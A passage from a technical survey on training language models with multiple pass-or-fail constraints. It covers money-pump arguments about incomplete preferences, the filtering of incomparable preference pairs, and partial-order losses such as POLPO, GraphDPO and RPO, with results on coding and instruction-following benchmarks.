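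Let A⁻ be summary A with a one-cent fee, A⁻⁻ the same summary with a two-cent fee, and B⁻ summary B with a one-cent fee. The agent prefers to pay less for the same summary, but it has no preference between any version of A and any version of B. It starts with A and knows it may receive up to four offers.

| Offer | Result of accepting | Result of declining |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ends with A⁻ | Offer 2 |
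| 2 | Ends with A⁻⁻ | Offer 3 |
| 3 | Ends with B | Offer 4 |
| 4 | Ends with B⁻ | Keeps A |

The agent can keep A for free by declining every offer. But if it works backwards from offer 4, it might choose either A or B⁻ there, since it prefers neither. Declining offer 3 risks B⁻, which is worse than B, and can't lead to anything better than B, so a cautious agent accepts B. At offer 2, it then might choose either A⁻⁻ or B, since again it prefers neither. Declining offer 1 risks A⁻⁻, which is worse than A⁻, and can't lead to anything better than A⁻. So the agent accepts offer 1 and pays a cent for the summary it already had.

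The argument relies on a rule of precaution. Under this rule, an agent should not give up A for a later choice between B and A⁻ unless it prefers B to A⁻. Gustafsson derives the rule from four premises.

1. Giving up A and later choosing A⁻ is an irrational sequence of choices.
2. If a sequence is irrational but the agent's beliefs and preferences are not, at least one choice in the sequence is irrational.
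3. Whether a choice is rational depends only on the options still open. When the agent chooses between B and A⁻, it can no longer have A, so choosing A⁻ is not irrational. The mistake must have been giving up A.
4. Whether a choice is rational doesn't depend on what the agent actually does later. Giving up A is therefore irrational even if the agent goes on to choose B.

The rest of the argument needs four more premises. The first two are that the agent reasons backwards from the last offer and that the sequence of offers is possible. The third is that knowingly paying for something one could have kept for free is irrational. The fourth is that preferences are irrational if they force such a payment in even one possible situation, however unlikely.

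Another premise is that if two options remain unranked when one gets slightly worse, they also remain unranked when the other does instead. Dominance on the three pass-or-fail constraints violates this premise. C is a worse version of A that is still unranked against B, but the only worse version of B meets no constraints, so A dominates it. With the fees in the example, the premise holds again.

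### Replies to the money pump

*There are no coherence theorems* points out that money-pump arguments, unlike theorems, depend on substantive assumptions that may be false. Defenders of preferences with gaps can therefore reject one of these assumptions, most commonly the claim that only the options still open matter.

One proposal is for an agent to choose a plan at the start and follow it unless it comes to prefer something else. An agent that plans to decline all four offers will choose A over B⁻ at the last offer, because it doesn't prefer B⁻, so it can safely decline the earlier offers. It never has to act against its preferences to follow the plan.

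Gustafsson objects that departing from the plan at offer 4 wouldn't be irrational. The agent never preferred A to B⁻. Its only reason to rule out B⁻ was that it could have had B for free, and B is no longer available. If the agent follows the plan only out of habit, premise 3 and the rule of precaution still hold. The plan blocks the argument only if rationality requires the agent to follow it even when it has no preference for doing so.

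The agent could instead refuse any option worse than one it has already declined. If it gave up A for B, it would then refuse C. In the four-offer case, an agent that has declined B must refuse B⁻, and one that has declined A⁻ must refuse A⁻⁻, so the agent never pays a fee. The rule requires a reliable record of past offers, and two agents with the same preferences may have to choose differently between A and B⁻ only because one of them has declined B. Gustafsson would call this a sunk-cost mistake, since B is gone for both agents.

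The gap remains under this rule. An agent that has traded A for B must refuse C, but may still choose either B or A⁺, because A⁺ is not worse than anything it has declined.

Other replies concern how a choice changes the person who makes it. Chang argues that by committing to one of two options on a par, we can create a new reason to stick with it. Nien-hê Hsieh suggests that someone who has chosen a career may come to value what it offers, which weakens the reasons for the alternative. Both replies suit careers better than a quick choice between two summaries. Broome doubts that choosing always creates such value, but also denies that ending up worse off than necessary is always irrational. On his view, reversing an earlier choice that one now rejects need not be irrational, even at a loss. Accepting this means giving up the principle that it is always irrational to knowingly pay for what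 one could have kept.

*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* proposes a rule for choosing among whole plans and gives conditions under which an agent that follows it avoids sure losses and missed sure gains. A comment on the paper objects that the agent's preferences still narrow under this rule, only at the start instead of later.

The objection is clearest under a simpler rule, where the agent picks one utility function from its set before the first offer and maximises it throughout the sequence. If every function in the set counts a fee as a loss, the agent never pays for something it could have kept for free. But within that sequence, it chooses as an agent with complete preferences would. The only difference is that it can pick another function for the next sequence.

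## Dropping incomparable pairs from training data

An agent with gaps in its preferences may still have to choose between two unranked options, but a designer assembling training data can leave incomparable pairs out. This keeps unsupported rankings out of the data. But it can shrink the dataset drastically, and it removes the only pairs that show how much of one constraint to give up for another.

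### From satisfaction vectors to pairs

To build preference pairs, the designer samples several responses to each prompt, checks each one against every constraint and compares their satisfaction vectors two at a time. Identical vectors give no reason to prefer either response, so the designer discards those pairs under every method.

The usual method is to choose the response that meets more constraints. *Reverse Preference Optimization for Complex Instruction Following* (Huang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes two problems with this. B and C tie, so they produce no pair. A and B do produce a pair, with A preferred, but training on it also teaches the model to leave out the source.

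A designer can instead keep only the pairs in which one response dominates the other. A stricter version requires the chosen response to be better on every constraint. This suits graded scores, which rarely tie, but it hardly works with pass-or-fail checks, because the chosen response would have to meet every constraint and the rejected one would have to fail them all.

Some methods drop whole responses rather than pairs. *GPDPO* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines one such filter from GD²PO, a method for group-relative training. The filter drops any response that is above the group's average on one constraint and below it on another. In the group of A, B, C and the fully successful D, the averages are 0.75 for length and 0.5 for language and for the source. A is above average on length and language but below average on the source, so the filter drops it. It drops B and C for similar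 reasons.

| Method | What it keeps from A, B, C and D |
|---|---|
| Ranking by total | D over A, B and C; A over B and C |
| Dominance pairs | D over A, B and C; A over C |
| Better on every constraint | No pairs |
| Filtering out responses | D alone |

D dominates all three responses that the filter drops. So a response can have mixed results relative to the group average and still be clearly better or worse than some members of the group.

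### How many pairs dominance can rank

Suppose every response meets each of K independent constraints with probability p. One response is worse than another on a given constraint only if it fails the constraint and the other meets it, which has probability p(1 − p). So it is at least as good on that constraint with probability a = 1 − p(1 − p), and on all K constraints with probability aᴷ.

This includes the cases in which the two vectors are identical. The responses get the same result on one constraint with probability b = p² + (1 − p)², and on all of them with probability bᴷ. The first response therefore dominates the second with probability aᴷ − bᴷ. The second is equally likely to dominate the first, so dominance ranks the pair with probability

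2(aᴷ − bᴷ).

| Chance of meeting each constraint | Number of constraints | Ranked by dominance | Incomparable | Identical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3 | 59.4% | 28.1% | 12.5% |
| 0.5 | 10 | 11.1% | 88.8% | 0.1% |
| 0.5 | 20 | 0.6% | 99.4% | Below 0.1% |
| 0.9 | 3 | 40.4% | 4.4% | 55.1% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 50.4% | 35.9% | 13.7% |
| 0.9 | 20 | 26.6% | 71.6% | 1.9% |

A better policy produces fewer incomparable pairs because its responses fail fewer constraints. But when the constraint list is short, many of its responses have identical vectors.

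Dropping incomparable pairs tends to leave pairs of responses that differ on few constraints. When two responses differ on a constraint, either is equally likely to be the one that meets it. If they differ on d constraints, all the differences favour the same response with probability 2¹⁻ᵈ, which is a half for two constraints and one in 16 for five. With ten constraints, each met with probability p = 0.5, two random responses differ on five constraints on average, but pairs that dominance can rank differ on only 3.4.

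Sampling more responses helps because the number of pairs grows roughly as the square of the number of responses. With 20 constraints and p = 0.5, a set of 19 responses contains about one dominance pair on average. Dominance pairs are far easier to find than full passes, since only about one response in a million meets all 20 constraints.

Real constraints are seldom independent. Dominance is more common when some responses are better all round, and rarer when constraints compete, as brevity and detail do. Huang, Lin and colleagues sampled five responses from Llama 3.1 8B for each of 5,000 queries to measure how often dominance occurs. They could build a pair with different totals for 77% of queries, but a pair in which the chosen response was no worse on any constraint for only 63%. A chosen response that met every constraint was available for 59% of queries with fewer than five constraints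 and 23% of those with five or more.

### Evidence for dropping conflicting pairs

Several papers call incomparable pairs conflicting pairs, because different objectives favour different responses. In *Reward Consistency*, Xu, Tong and colleagues (2025) give the clearest evidence for dropping them. They first used DPO to make a Llama 3 model harmless, then continued training on 10,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, a dataset they used to teach helpfulness. In only some of these pairs was the more helpful response also the more harmless one.

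They measured harmlessness as the share of responses to a set of harmful requests that a safety classifier classified as harmless. To measure helpfulness, they used GPT-4o to compare the model's answers to ordinary questions with those of the original model, before either stage of training.

| Data for the second stage | Harmless rate | Helpfulness win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None (trained for harmlessness only) | 90.4% | 35.9% |
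| All pairs | 56.5% | 72.3% |
| Only pairs in which the objectives don't agree | 43.1% | 74.1% |
| Only pairs in which the objectives agree | 91.0% | 43.4% |

Training on agreeing pairs preserved harmlessness but lost about four fifths of the helpfulness gain. The comparison didn't include a random subset of the same size, so the smaller amount of data may explain part of that loss. It probably doesn't explain all of it, because the pairs without agreement are also a subset and produced the largest gain.

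Harmlessness falls because the DPO update on a pair pushes the model in exactly the opposite direction to the update for any objective that ranks the rejected response higher. Xu, Tong and colleagues prove, for two existing multi-objective versions of DPO, that the updates for two objectives avoid opposing each other only on pairs where both objectives rank the responses the same way. The proof covers only the update from a single pair. An update on one prompt also changes the model's behaviour on others, so training could still reduce harmlessness even if the objectives rank every pair the same way.

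Such conflicts are common in published datasets. In HelpSteer2, another helpfulness dataset, the preferred response is no more harmless than the rejected one in 40% of pairs.

### What agreeing pairs cannot teach

A response is Pareto-optimal if no other available response dominates it. Two Pareto-optimal responses either have equal scores or are incomparable, so dropping incomparable pairs removes every comparison that could have shown which trade-off to make between them. A model trained on the remaining data can learn to avoid dominated responses, but not which Pareto-optimal response to prefer.

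Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Objective Preference Optimization*, demonstrate the problem with an artificial task. Given a number x between 0 and 1, a policy picks another number y in the same range. One pair of rewards they use is

r₁ = eˣ + √y − y and r₂ = −sin x − y².

For any x, the first reward is highest at y = 0.25 and the second at y = 0. Lowering y raises both rewards until y reaches 0.25, but lowering it further, from 0.25 to 0, raises the second and reduces the first. Every y from 0 to 0.25 is therefore Pareto-optimal, and the two rewards rank any two numbers in that range in opposite orders.

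Agnihotri and colleagues used DPO to train policies on labels from each of two rewards alone, labels on which both rewards agreed, and labels from a weighted sum of the two. All the policies missed large parts of the Pareto front, the set of results from Pareto-optimal choices. The labels were noisy, so some pairs between 0 and 0.25 would have passed the agreement test by chance.

A designer who wants one model doesn't need the whole Pareto front. The more serious problem with training only on pairs on which all the constraints agree is that nobody chooses where on the front the model should end up. Its position depends on the starting model and on which dominated responses it happens to produce.

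Their alternative, MOPO, lets the designer make this choice by maximising one objective subject to limits on the others. In the artificial task at x = 0, requiring the second reward to be at least −0.01 limits y to at most 0.1. The first reward is then highest at y = 0.1. Other limits lead to other points on the front.

For language models, MOPO works directly on preference labels. It maximises how often people would prefer the model's responses on a primary objective, while requiring a minimum rate on each other objective and penalising departures from a reference model. If an objective falls below its minimum, the algorithm increases that objective's weight, as with the adjusted multipliers for constrained tasks. The right minimums are usually unknown, so MOPO sets them during training as a fraction of the rates a recent version of the policy achieved.

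In a test with three objectives, each scored by its own reward model, training on agreeing pairs did better than a weighted version of DPO but worse than MOPO.

| Method | Helpfulness | Humour | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted DPO | 0.04 | −0.09 | 0.08 |
| DPO on agreeing pairs | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| MOPO | 0.39 | 0.22 | 0.17 |

With two objectives, the weighted version usually did better than training only on pairs where the objectives agree. MOPO changes the algorithm as well as the data, so its lead doesn't show how much dropping the conflicting pairs hurt.

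### Keeping conflicts and labelling each objective

In *Objective-Conditioned Active Preference Learning for Multi-Objective Alignment*, Vu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) varied only whether conflicting pairs were allowed, keeping the training algorithm and the number of labels fixed. In their setting, labels cost money, and each label records which of two responses is better on one objective. A designer can therefore ask which response is more harmless without asking which is more helpful.

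OGC-DPO chooses the questions whose answers should change the policy most. Let q be the probability that the first response is preferred under the current policy's implied preferences, and let pₖ be the estimated probability that objective k favours it. The expected DPO update from a label is proportional to |q − pₖ|. OGC-DPO multiplies this gap by a measure of how much the update would differ from earlier updates for the same objective.

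If the policy's preference on a pair already matches an objective's, a new label will probably change little. On a conflicting pair, the policy can't match both objectives. If one objective gives the first response a 0.9 probability of being preferred and the other gives it 0.2, the policy's own probability must differ from at least one of them by 0.35 or more. The method therefore selects many conflicting pairs, even though it has no rule for seeking them out.

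Vu and colleagues tested three models with 3 to 9 billion parameters on datasets with two, four and five objectives, using 1,800 labels each time. When they excluded conflicting pairs and used all 1,800 labels on other pairs, average reward fell in all nine combinations of model and dataset. It fell most for two of the models on PKU-SafeRLHF, which covers helpfulness and harmlessness. Without the exclusion, conflicting pairs made up 50–60% of the selected pairs on that dataset, 29–44% on UltraFeedback and 58–80% on HelpSteer.

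The evidence from UltraFeedback and HelpSteer is weaker than the count of nine makes it seem. Reward models scored the responses, and the higher-scoring response in each pair was labeled better with probability σ(difference in scores). On those two datasets, the scores lie roughly between 0 and 1. In one of the paper's HelpSteer examples, the helpfulness scores differ by about 0.02, so the higher-scoring response would be labeled better only 50.5% of the time. Many labels must have been close to random, which would explain why all the methods scored almost the same there. On PKU-SafeRLHF, the scores often differ by several points or more, so the labels were much more reliable.

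A large expected update isn't necessarily useful. If two objectives favour the first response with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1 and the policy is at 0.5, their labels would produce expected updates of equal size in opposite directions, which would cancel if the objectives had equal weights.

Vu and colleagues distinguish informative conflicts from uninformative ones. In one of their informative examples, a user asks for help with a phishing website. One response refuses but explains how to collect data legitimately, and the other only refuses. The first scores 16.9 points higher on helpfulness and 6.2 points lower on harmlessness. It therefore has the higher weighted sum unless harmlessness is given more than about 2.7 times the weight of helpfulness, so most designers would have little trouble ranking the pair.

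In one uninformative pair, both responses refuse to give out a senator's home address in almost the same words, but one scores 0.25 points lower on helpfulness and 2.7 points higher on harmlessness. A filter for conflicts would drop both this pair and the phishing pair. Treating very small differences as ties would remove many accidental conflicts while keeping the informative ones.

### Recovering rankings from filtered responses

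Xu, Chen and colleagues studied the GD²PO filter on models learning to call software tools. In one setting, the model received rewards for correct calls and for the length of its reasoning, up to 512 words. Another setting added a reward for correct format. Each group contained four responses.

The filter often dropped good responses. With two rewards, 23% of the responses it dropped made exactly the right tool calls, and with three rewards, 27% did. Dominance could still rank 88% and 87% of them, respectively, against at least one other response in their group.

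The filter's decision on a response also depended on which other responses were in the group. Adding 60 responses to a group of four changed the decision for 16% of the original responses when there were two rewards and 27% when there were three. Adding responses can't change whether one response dominates another, because that depends only on the two responses' scores.

Their method, GPDPO, keeps the filter for the ordinary update and adds a loss for each dominance pair that includes a filtered response:

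−log σ(β(u_winner − u_loser)).

Here u is the average change in the log-probability of a response's tokens since the model generated the response. The loss changes only the probabilities of filtered-out responses, and uses the responses that passed the filter as a fixed comparison.

In the group of A, B, C and D, the ordinary update acts only on D. The extra loss has four terms: D over A, D over B, D over C and A over C. The incomparable pairs, A with B and B with C, add nothing to the loss. At the first update, all four terms push equally hard, so A's downward push from losing to D cancels its upward push from beating C. B gets one downward push and C gets two.

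The table shows the percentage of 597 test questions that each model answered correctly. GDPO, described earlier, normalises each reward separately and doesn't filter responses.

| Model and number of rewards | GRPO | GDPO | GD²PO (filter) | GPDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, two | 60.5 | 61.0 | 62.5 | 65.0 |
| Qwen3-4B, two | 64.8 | 65.5 | 64.7 | 66.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, three | 59.8 | 61.1 | 62.5 | 63.3 |
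| Qwen3-4B, three | 64.2 | 62.3 | 63.3 | 65.3 |

GPDPO came first in every row, but its lead over the filter alone was five to 15 questions, and each result comes from one selected training run. The filter alone did better than GDPO in three of the four rows, so dropping responses wasn't harmful overall.

Further tests on the smaller model with two rewards compared ways of ranking the filtered responses. Ranking by total reward gave 61.8% correct, below the 62.5% from the filter alone. Requiring the winner to be better on both rewards gave 63.5%, and ordinary dominance, which allows a tie on one reward, gave 65.0%. Allowing ties matters because about 88% of the dominance pairs had one.

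More than half of the dominance pairs tied on correctness and differed only in reasoning length. Those pairs taught the model to reason longer, whether or not its answer was right. Dominance avoids trading correctness for length, but it still counts length as a benefit in itself.

### Turning a conflict into a clear preference

Reverse Preference Optimization (RPO), a method from Huang, Lin and colleagues, keeps conflicting pairs and changes the prompt. It reverses every constraint that the chosen response fails. If A is chosen, the request becomes a French summary of under 100 words that doesn't name its source. If B is chosen, it becomes a summary of at least 100 words, not in French, that names its source. In both cases, the chosen response meets all three constraints and the other meets none.

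Reversing the failed constraints turns one incomparable pair into two clear preferences without any new responses. The hindsight method from Zhang and colleagues deletes failed constraints instead, which would also put A ahead of B under A's new prompt, but on two constraints rather than three. RPO adds to the DPO loss a margin that grows with the number of constraints on which the two responses differ.

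The table gives the percentage of responses that met every constraint on SysBench, a test of multi-turn conversations with developer instructions. The DPO models learned from pairs ranked by total.

| Starting model | DPO | RPO |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.7 | 71.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 75.1 | 81.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 63.1 | 67.2 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 79.2 | 81.0 |

The extra pairs that RPO produces from the same responses don't explain its gain. With 5,000 pairs for each method, the smaller Llama model scored 66.7% with DPO and 70.9% with RPO. Training also seemed to work better on pairs that differed on more constraints. Pairs that differed on one constraint gave 67.7%, while pairs that differed on two or more gave about 70%. Dominance pairs tend to differ on few constraints, so this may be another disadvantage of keeping only those pairs. Huang, Lin and colleagues did not train a model on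 dominance pairs alone, so their results show that reversal beats ranking by total but don't show whether it beats dropping incomparable pairs.

Some constraints have no usable opposite, and others have one that a designer wouldn't want to teach. Reversing a ban on publishing private addresses would train the model to publish them on request. Wrong verdicts also do more damage. If a French summary wrongly fails the language check, the new prompt will require a summary that isn't in French, and the French summary will be treated as the perfect answer.

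The designer can also keep the prompt and look for better responses. SIPO, from *Self-Improvement Towards Pareto Optimality* (2025), has the model generate responses that are better than both members of a conflicting pair on every objective, and trains it to prefer them. For A and B, only a summary like D would qualify. Such responses are harder to find as the number of constraints grows. With ten independent constraints and p = 0.5, only about one new response in 110 is at least as good as both members of a random pair on every constraint.

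Xu, Tong and colleagues use a less demanding method. For each prompt, they sample eight new responses and add the two from the original dataset. Among the pairs in which one response scores higher on every objective, they keep the one with the largest difference on the objective they are currently training. They found a suitable pair for every prompt with two objectives, and for all but 30 prompts with three.

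On UltraFeedback, this raised the helpfulness win rate from 43.4% with the original agreeing pairs to 71.1%, almost as high as with the full dataset. The harmless rate was 84.4%, compared with 56.5% for the full dataset. Better pairs on which the objectives agreed therefore recovered most of the helpfulness lost by dropping incomparable pairs.

Requiring agreement did reduce helpfulness, however. In a similar experiment on HelpSteer2, the researchers sampled new responses in the same way but selected pairs for helpfulness without requiring agreement. The helpfulness win rate was 70%, compared with 63% when they required agreement, but the harmless rate fell from 84% to 70%.

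### Why the results differ

The experiments for and against dropping conflicting pairs used labels with different meanings. In the UltraFeedback experiment by Xu, Tong and colleagues, each pair had one label, which marked the more helpful response. Plain DPO treats that label as an overall preference, so a more helpful but more harmful response counts as better. Vu and colleagues recorded which objective each label was about and calculated a separate update for each objective before combining the updates. Dropping conflicting pairs therefore removes misleading overall preferences from the UltraFeedback data, but it removes accurate judgements about single objectives from Vu and colleagues' data.

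Separate objectives help only if the training gives each one enough weight. Xu, Tong and colleagues trained on the full dataset using a multi-objective version of DPO with a weight of 0.9 on helpfulness, and the harmless rate fell to 42.5%, even lower than with plain DPO.

Checking for conflicts can also be expensive when judgements are the main cost. An annotator may have to give five judgements to find out whether a pair conflicts on five objectives, and discarding the pair afterwards wastes most of them.

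The studies also measure success differently. Vu and colleagues report how excluding conflicting pairs affects the average reward, which rises whenever a gain on one objective outweighs a loss on another. Pairs on which the objectives agree contain no examples of such trade-offs. Xu, Tong and colleagues wanted to protect harmlessness while improving helpfulness, so even a trade-off that raised the average could count as a failure.

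It also matters whether a single response can meet all the constraints. A model can usually refuse a harmful request and still offer something useful, so a designer often loses little by replacing a conflicting pair with one in which the better response is both harmless and helpful. But in the earlier example where naming the source breaks the language check, the best summaries are A, which is in French, and E, which names the source. Dropping the pair leaves the choice between them to the starting model's existing tendencies. More sampling won't produce a summary that is better than both, so the designer has to ask users which one they prefer.

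A search can fail even when the constraints are compatible, because responses that satisfy a long list of them may be rare. For example, if a model meets each of ten compatible constraints half the time, eight new samples will usually not include a response that beats both members of a conflicting pair.

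## Training on the partial order

Training on separate dominance pairs breaks up a relation that covers the whole group of responses. In November 2026, Yamashita and colleagues proposed Partial-Order Likelihood Policy Optimization (POLPO), which trains on the whole relation at once. It raises the probability that all the dominance rankings in a group hold simultaneously, and sets no target for incomparable pairs.

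### From a group of responses to a loss

Each POLPO update goes through the same steps.

1. The current policy writes a group of responses to one prompt, eight or 16 in the experiments.
2. The checks give each response a satisfaction vector.
3. The algorithm compares every pair of vectors and records which responses dominate which. It leaves incomparable responses and responses with identical vectors unranked.
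4. Each response gets its DPO score, s = β log(π/π_ref), where π and π_ref are its probabilities under the current policy and the frozen starting model, and β is a constant.
5. The scores determine a probability for every complete ranking of the group. The algorithm adds up the probabilities of the rankings that respect every recorded dominance relation. The loss is minus the logarithm of this total.

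The last step uses the Plackett–Luce model, a standard probability model that fills a ranking from the top. Each response has a weight of eˢ, and its chance of taking the next place is its weight divided by the total weight of the responses not yet placed. Adding up the probabilities of the compatible rankings is an older idea than POLPO. *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models from Structured Partial Orders* (2019) treats a partial order as the event that the complete ranking extends it.

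Among summaries A, B and C, the only dominance relation is A over C. Three of the six complete rankings respect it: A-B-C, A-C-B and B-A-C. If the weights are 2 for A and 1 each for B and C, these rankings have probabilities of 1/4, 1/4 and 1/6, which add up to 2/3. If B's weight rises to 5, the probabilities become 5/24, 1/24 and 10/24, and the total is still 2/3.

This holds for any weights a, b and c. A takes first place with probability a/(a + b + c), and then B and C can follow in either order. B takes first place with probability b/(a + b + c), and then A must beat C, which has probability a/(a + c). The total is

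a/(a + b + c) + b/(a + b + c) × a/(a + c) = a/(a + c) = e^(s_A)/(e^(s_A) + e^(s_C)).

B drops out, and the loss is the ordinary DPO loss for A over C.

The chance of completing a ranking correctly depends only on which responses remain, so the algorithm needs at most one calculation for each subset of responses. For 16 responses, that is at most 65,536 calculations, while listing every ranking would be impractical because there are more than 20 trillion. In the coding experiments with groups of eight, computing this loss instead of GRPO's added less than 0.1% to the training time.

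POLPO still gives every response a single score, which places B somewhere relative to A and C. But the designer doesn't set these scores as targets, as they would with a reward. Using the pass rate as the reward trains the policy to favour A over B, whereas POLPO's loss for these three summaries doesn't depend on B's score. B's probability can still change, because one network produces all the responses and an update for A and C affects B too. The trained policy will therefore favour either A or B even though nobody chose between them, as also happens after training only on pairs where the objectives agree.

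### One joint probability or several separate ones

Yamashita and colleagues compare POLPO with DPO-Pareto, which applies the DPO loss to every dominance pair and averages the results. The two methods differ when pairs share a response. Suppose the group is B, C and the fully successful D, which dominates the other two. At the start of training all scores are equal, so D has a probability of 1/2 of ranking above B and the same probability of ranking above C. Multiplying these gives 1/4, but the probability that D ranks above both is 1/3. The two relations aren't independent, because a ranking with D above B is also more likely to have D above C.

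When A is also in the group, POLPO's total is the probability that D comes first times the probability that A beats C, or 1/4 × 1/2 = 1/8. The table shows how strongly each method initially pushes the four responses up or down. The scale differs between columns, so only the signs and proportions within a column matter.

| Response | POLPO | DPO-Pareto, pairs added up | GRPO, pass rate | GRPO, all-pass |
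|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (1, 1, 0) | +0.25 | 0 | +0.30 | −0.58 |
| B (0, 0, 1) | −0.25 | −0.50 | −0.90 | −0.58 |
| C (1, 0, 0) | −0.75 | −1.00 | −0.90 | −0.58 |
| D (1, 1, 1) | +0.75 | +1.50 | +1.51 | +1.73 |

POLPO makes A more likely, while DPO-Pareto leaves its probability unchanged. POLPO also pushes C's probability down three times as hard as B's, because both A and D dominate C but only D dominates B.

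*Beyond Pairs* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) introduces GraphDPO, which lies between the two. For each response that dominates at least one other, GraphDPO computes a loss equal to minus the logarithm of the probability that the response ranks first among itself and those it dominates. In the group of four, one loss compares D with the other three responses and the other compares A with C. GraphDPO averages these losses, while POLPO's loss is their sum.

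The methods differ when two unranked responses dominate the same third response. If D and another full pass, D′, both dominate C, POLPO uses the probability that C comes last, which is 1/3 at equal scores. GraphDPO uses two separate comparisons, D against C and D′ against C, each with probability 1/2. Groups like this are common; in coding, the two losses differed in about 80–90% of the groups that contained any dominance. Liu, Sun and colleagues describe their loss as a surrogate because, for partial orders in general, it isn't the likelihood of any single ranking model.

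The GraphDPO experiments also didn't test its loss on dominance. They sorted responses into levels, by share of tests passed for programs and by correctness for mathematics. Levels treat incomparable responses as ties, so they cannot represent even the example of A, B and C. On APPS, a set of programming problems, the GraphDPO model scored 72.9% without using reference solutions, compared with 68.7% for GRPO. That result supports using the loss on responses ranked by pass rate. In the experiments below, Yamashita and colleagues apply it to the dominance relation.

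### One input that the pass rate neglects

The clearest evidence for dominance comes from an artificial task based on FizzBuzz, a beginner's programming exercise. In one version, a program receives a number and must return "Fizz" for a multiple of 3, "Buzz" for a multiple of 11, "FizzBuzz" for a multiple of both, and otherwise the number itself. The policy fills in three branches, each with a divisor from 2 to 60 and one of the three words, and the program runs the first branch that applies. Returning the correct output for each input from 1 to 60 is a separate constraint. Two of the about 5.5 million ways to fill in the branches are correct.

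Yamashita and colleagues ran each method five times on three pairs of divisors. They also tested two variants that keep POLPO's likelihood but change the ranking. POLPO-Rate ranks programs by the number of checks they pass, and POLPO-All ranks programs that pass every check above all the others, with no other distinctions. The table shows how many runs reached a 90% chance of writing a correct program within 512,000 samples.

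| Method | Divisors 3 and 5 | Divisors 3 and 7 | Divisors 3 and 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, all-pass | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| GRPO, pass rate | 3 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| POLPO-All | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| POLPO-Rate | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| POLPO | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

POLPO needed about 96,000 to 100,000 programs on average. The all-pass reward gave the policy almost nothing to learn from, because 512,000 programs sampled from the starting policy would include only 0.2 correct ones on average.

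The pass rate failed for a different reason. With divisors 3 and 11, 33 is the only input up to 60 that is a multiple of both. After 153,600 programs, the policies trained with GRPO on the pass rate passed 98% of the checks on average but had a 0.03% chance of handling 33 correctly. The policies trained with POLPO had a 99.3% chance.

Two imperfect programs show why. The first checks for multiples of 3 and then for multiples of 11, so it fails only on 33 and passes 59 checks. The second starts with the correct branch for 33 and then checks for multiples of 11, but has no useful branch for 3, so it fails on the other 19 multiples of 3 and passes 41 checks. The pass rate strongly favours the first program, and as the policy settles on it, the branch for 33 disappears. Adding that branch later doesn't help unless it comes before the branch for 3. Dominance doesn't rank either program above the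 other, but it does rank the second above an otherwise identical program without the branch for 33, so the branch survives until the policy combines it with the others.

The choice of ranking matters here even when the likelihood stays the same. When the largest allowed divisor was 15 and the target divisors were 3 and 5, POLPO reached 90% in all five runs, but POLPO-Rate did so in only one. The all-pass reward also succeeded in all five, because correct programs appeared much more often. Yamashita and colleagues designed the task to isolate this difficulty, so it doesn't show how often the difficulty arises with ordinary prompts.

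### Programs and unit tests

The differences are smaller on real programming problems. The table gives the percentage of test problems for which a model's single answer passed every test. MBPP consists of short Python problems with three tests each, and its ± figures are standard deviations over three training runs. The APPS column covers the introductory problems and comes from a single run of a 1.5-billion-parameter model.

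| Training | MBPP, Qwen3-0.6B | MBPP, Qwen3-4B | APPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.0 | 62.4 | 20.5 |
| GRPO, all-pass | 41.5 ± 1.0 | 66.5 ± 0.3 | 23.6 |
| GRPO, pass rate | 42.5 ± 0.6 | 66.6 ± 0.5 | 23.3 |
| GraphDPO on dominance | 41.3 ± 1.4 | 65.9 ± 1.0 | 21.8 |
| DPO-Pareto | 39.7 ± 2.3 | 66.3 ± 0.8 | 21.7 |
| POLPO | 44.7 ± 0.6 | 67.9 ± 0.8 | 25.9 |

On MBPP, POLPO beat the pass-rate reward by 2.3 points with the smaller model, more than three times the spread of either method. With the larger model, the lead was 1.3 points, too small to distinguish clearly from chance with three runs. The larger model gained more in the average share of tests passed, which was 75.5% with POLPO and 71.2% with the pass-rate reward. On APPS, the closest competitor was an all-pass reward with REINFORCE++, an algorithm that normalises over the whole batch. It scored 24.3%, 1.6 points below POLPO.

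Yamashita and colleagues also trained one model per method on AceCode, a larger set of programming problems. They tested each model on two other benchmarks, one with 164 problems and one with 378, using each benchmark's original tests and a stricter set. POLPO tied with the all-pass reward in one of the four comparisons and solved three, five and seven more problems in the others.

GraphDPO did worse than GRPO on APPS in the experiments by Yamashita and colleagues, but better in those by Liu, Sun and colleagues. Liu, Sun and colleagues used a larger model, a ranking by pass rate and a β of 0.5, while Yamashita and colleagues used dominance and a β of 0.001. These differences could easily matter as much as the form of the loss.

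### Written instructions

The next table covers the three instruction-following datasets used in the first section's comparison of training signals. The figures for IFM5 and MulDimIF show complete satisfaction after training a 4-billion-parameter model, averaged over three runs. For MathIF, a response must also answer a mathematics problem correctly, and the figures come from single runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model that reasons before answering.

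| Training | IFM5, all prompts | IFM5, five constraints | MulDimIF | MathIF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.1 | 3.7 | 57.3 | 6.2 |
| GRPO, all-pass | 56.4 ± 0.8 | 19.8 ± 2.6 | 88.3 ± 0.2 | 22.6 |
| GRPO, pass rate | 57.1 ± 1.7 | 20.5 ± 1.1 | 89.1 ± 1.0 | 30.7 |
| GraphDPO on dominance | 59.6 ± 2.2 | 24.4 ± 2.7 | 89.7 ± 0.8 | 24.8 |
| DPO-Pareto | 61.0 ± 0.6 | 25.2 ± 3.0 | 89.0 ± 0.4 | 31.9 |
| POLPO | 61.3 ± 0.2 | 26.2 ± 3.5 | 90.1 ± 0.7 | 33.8 |

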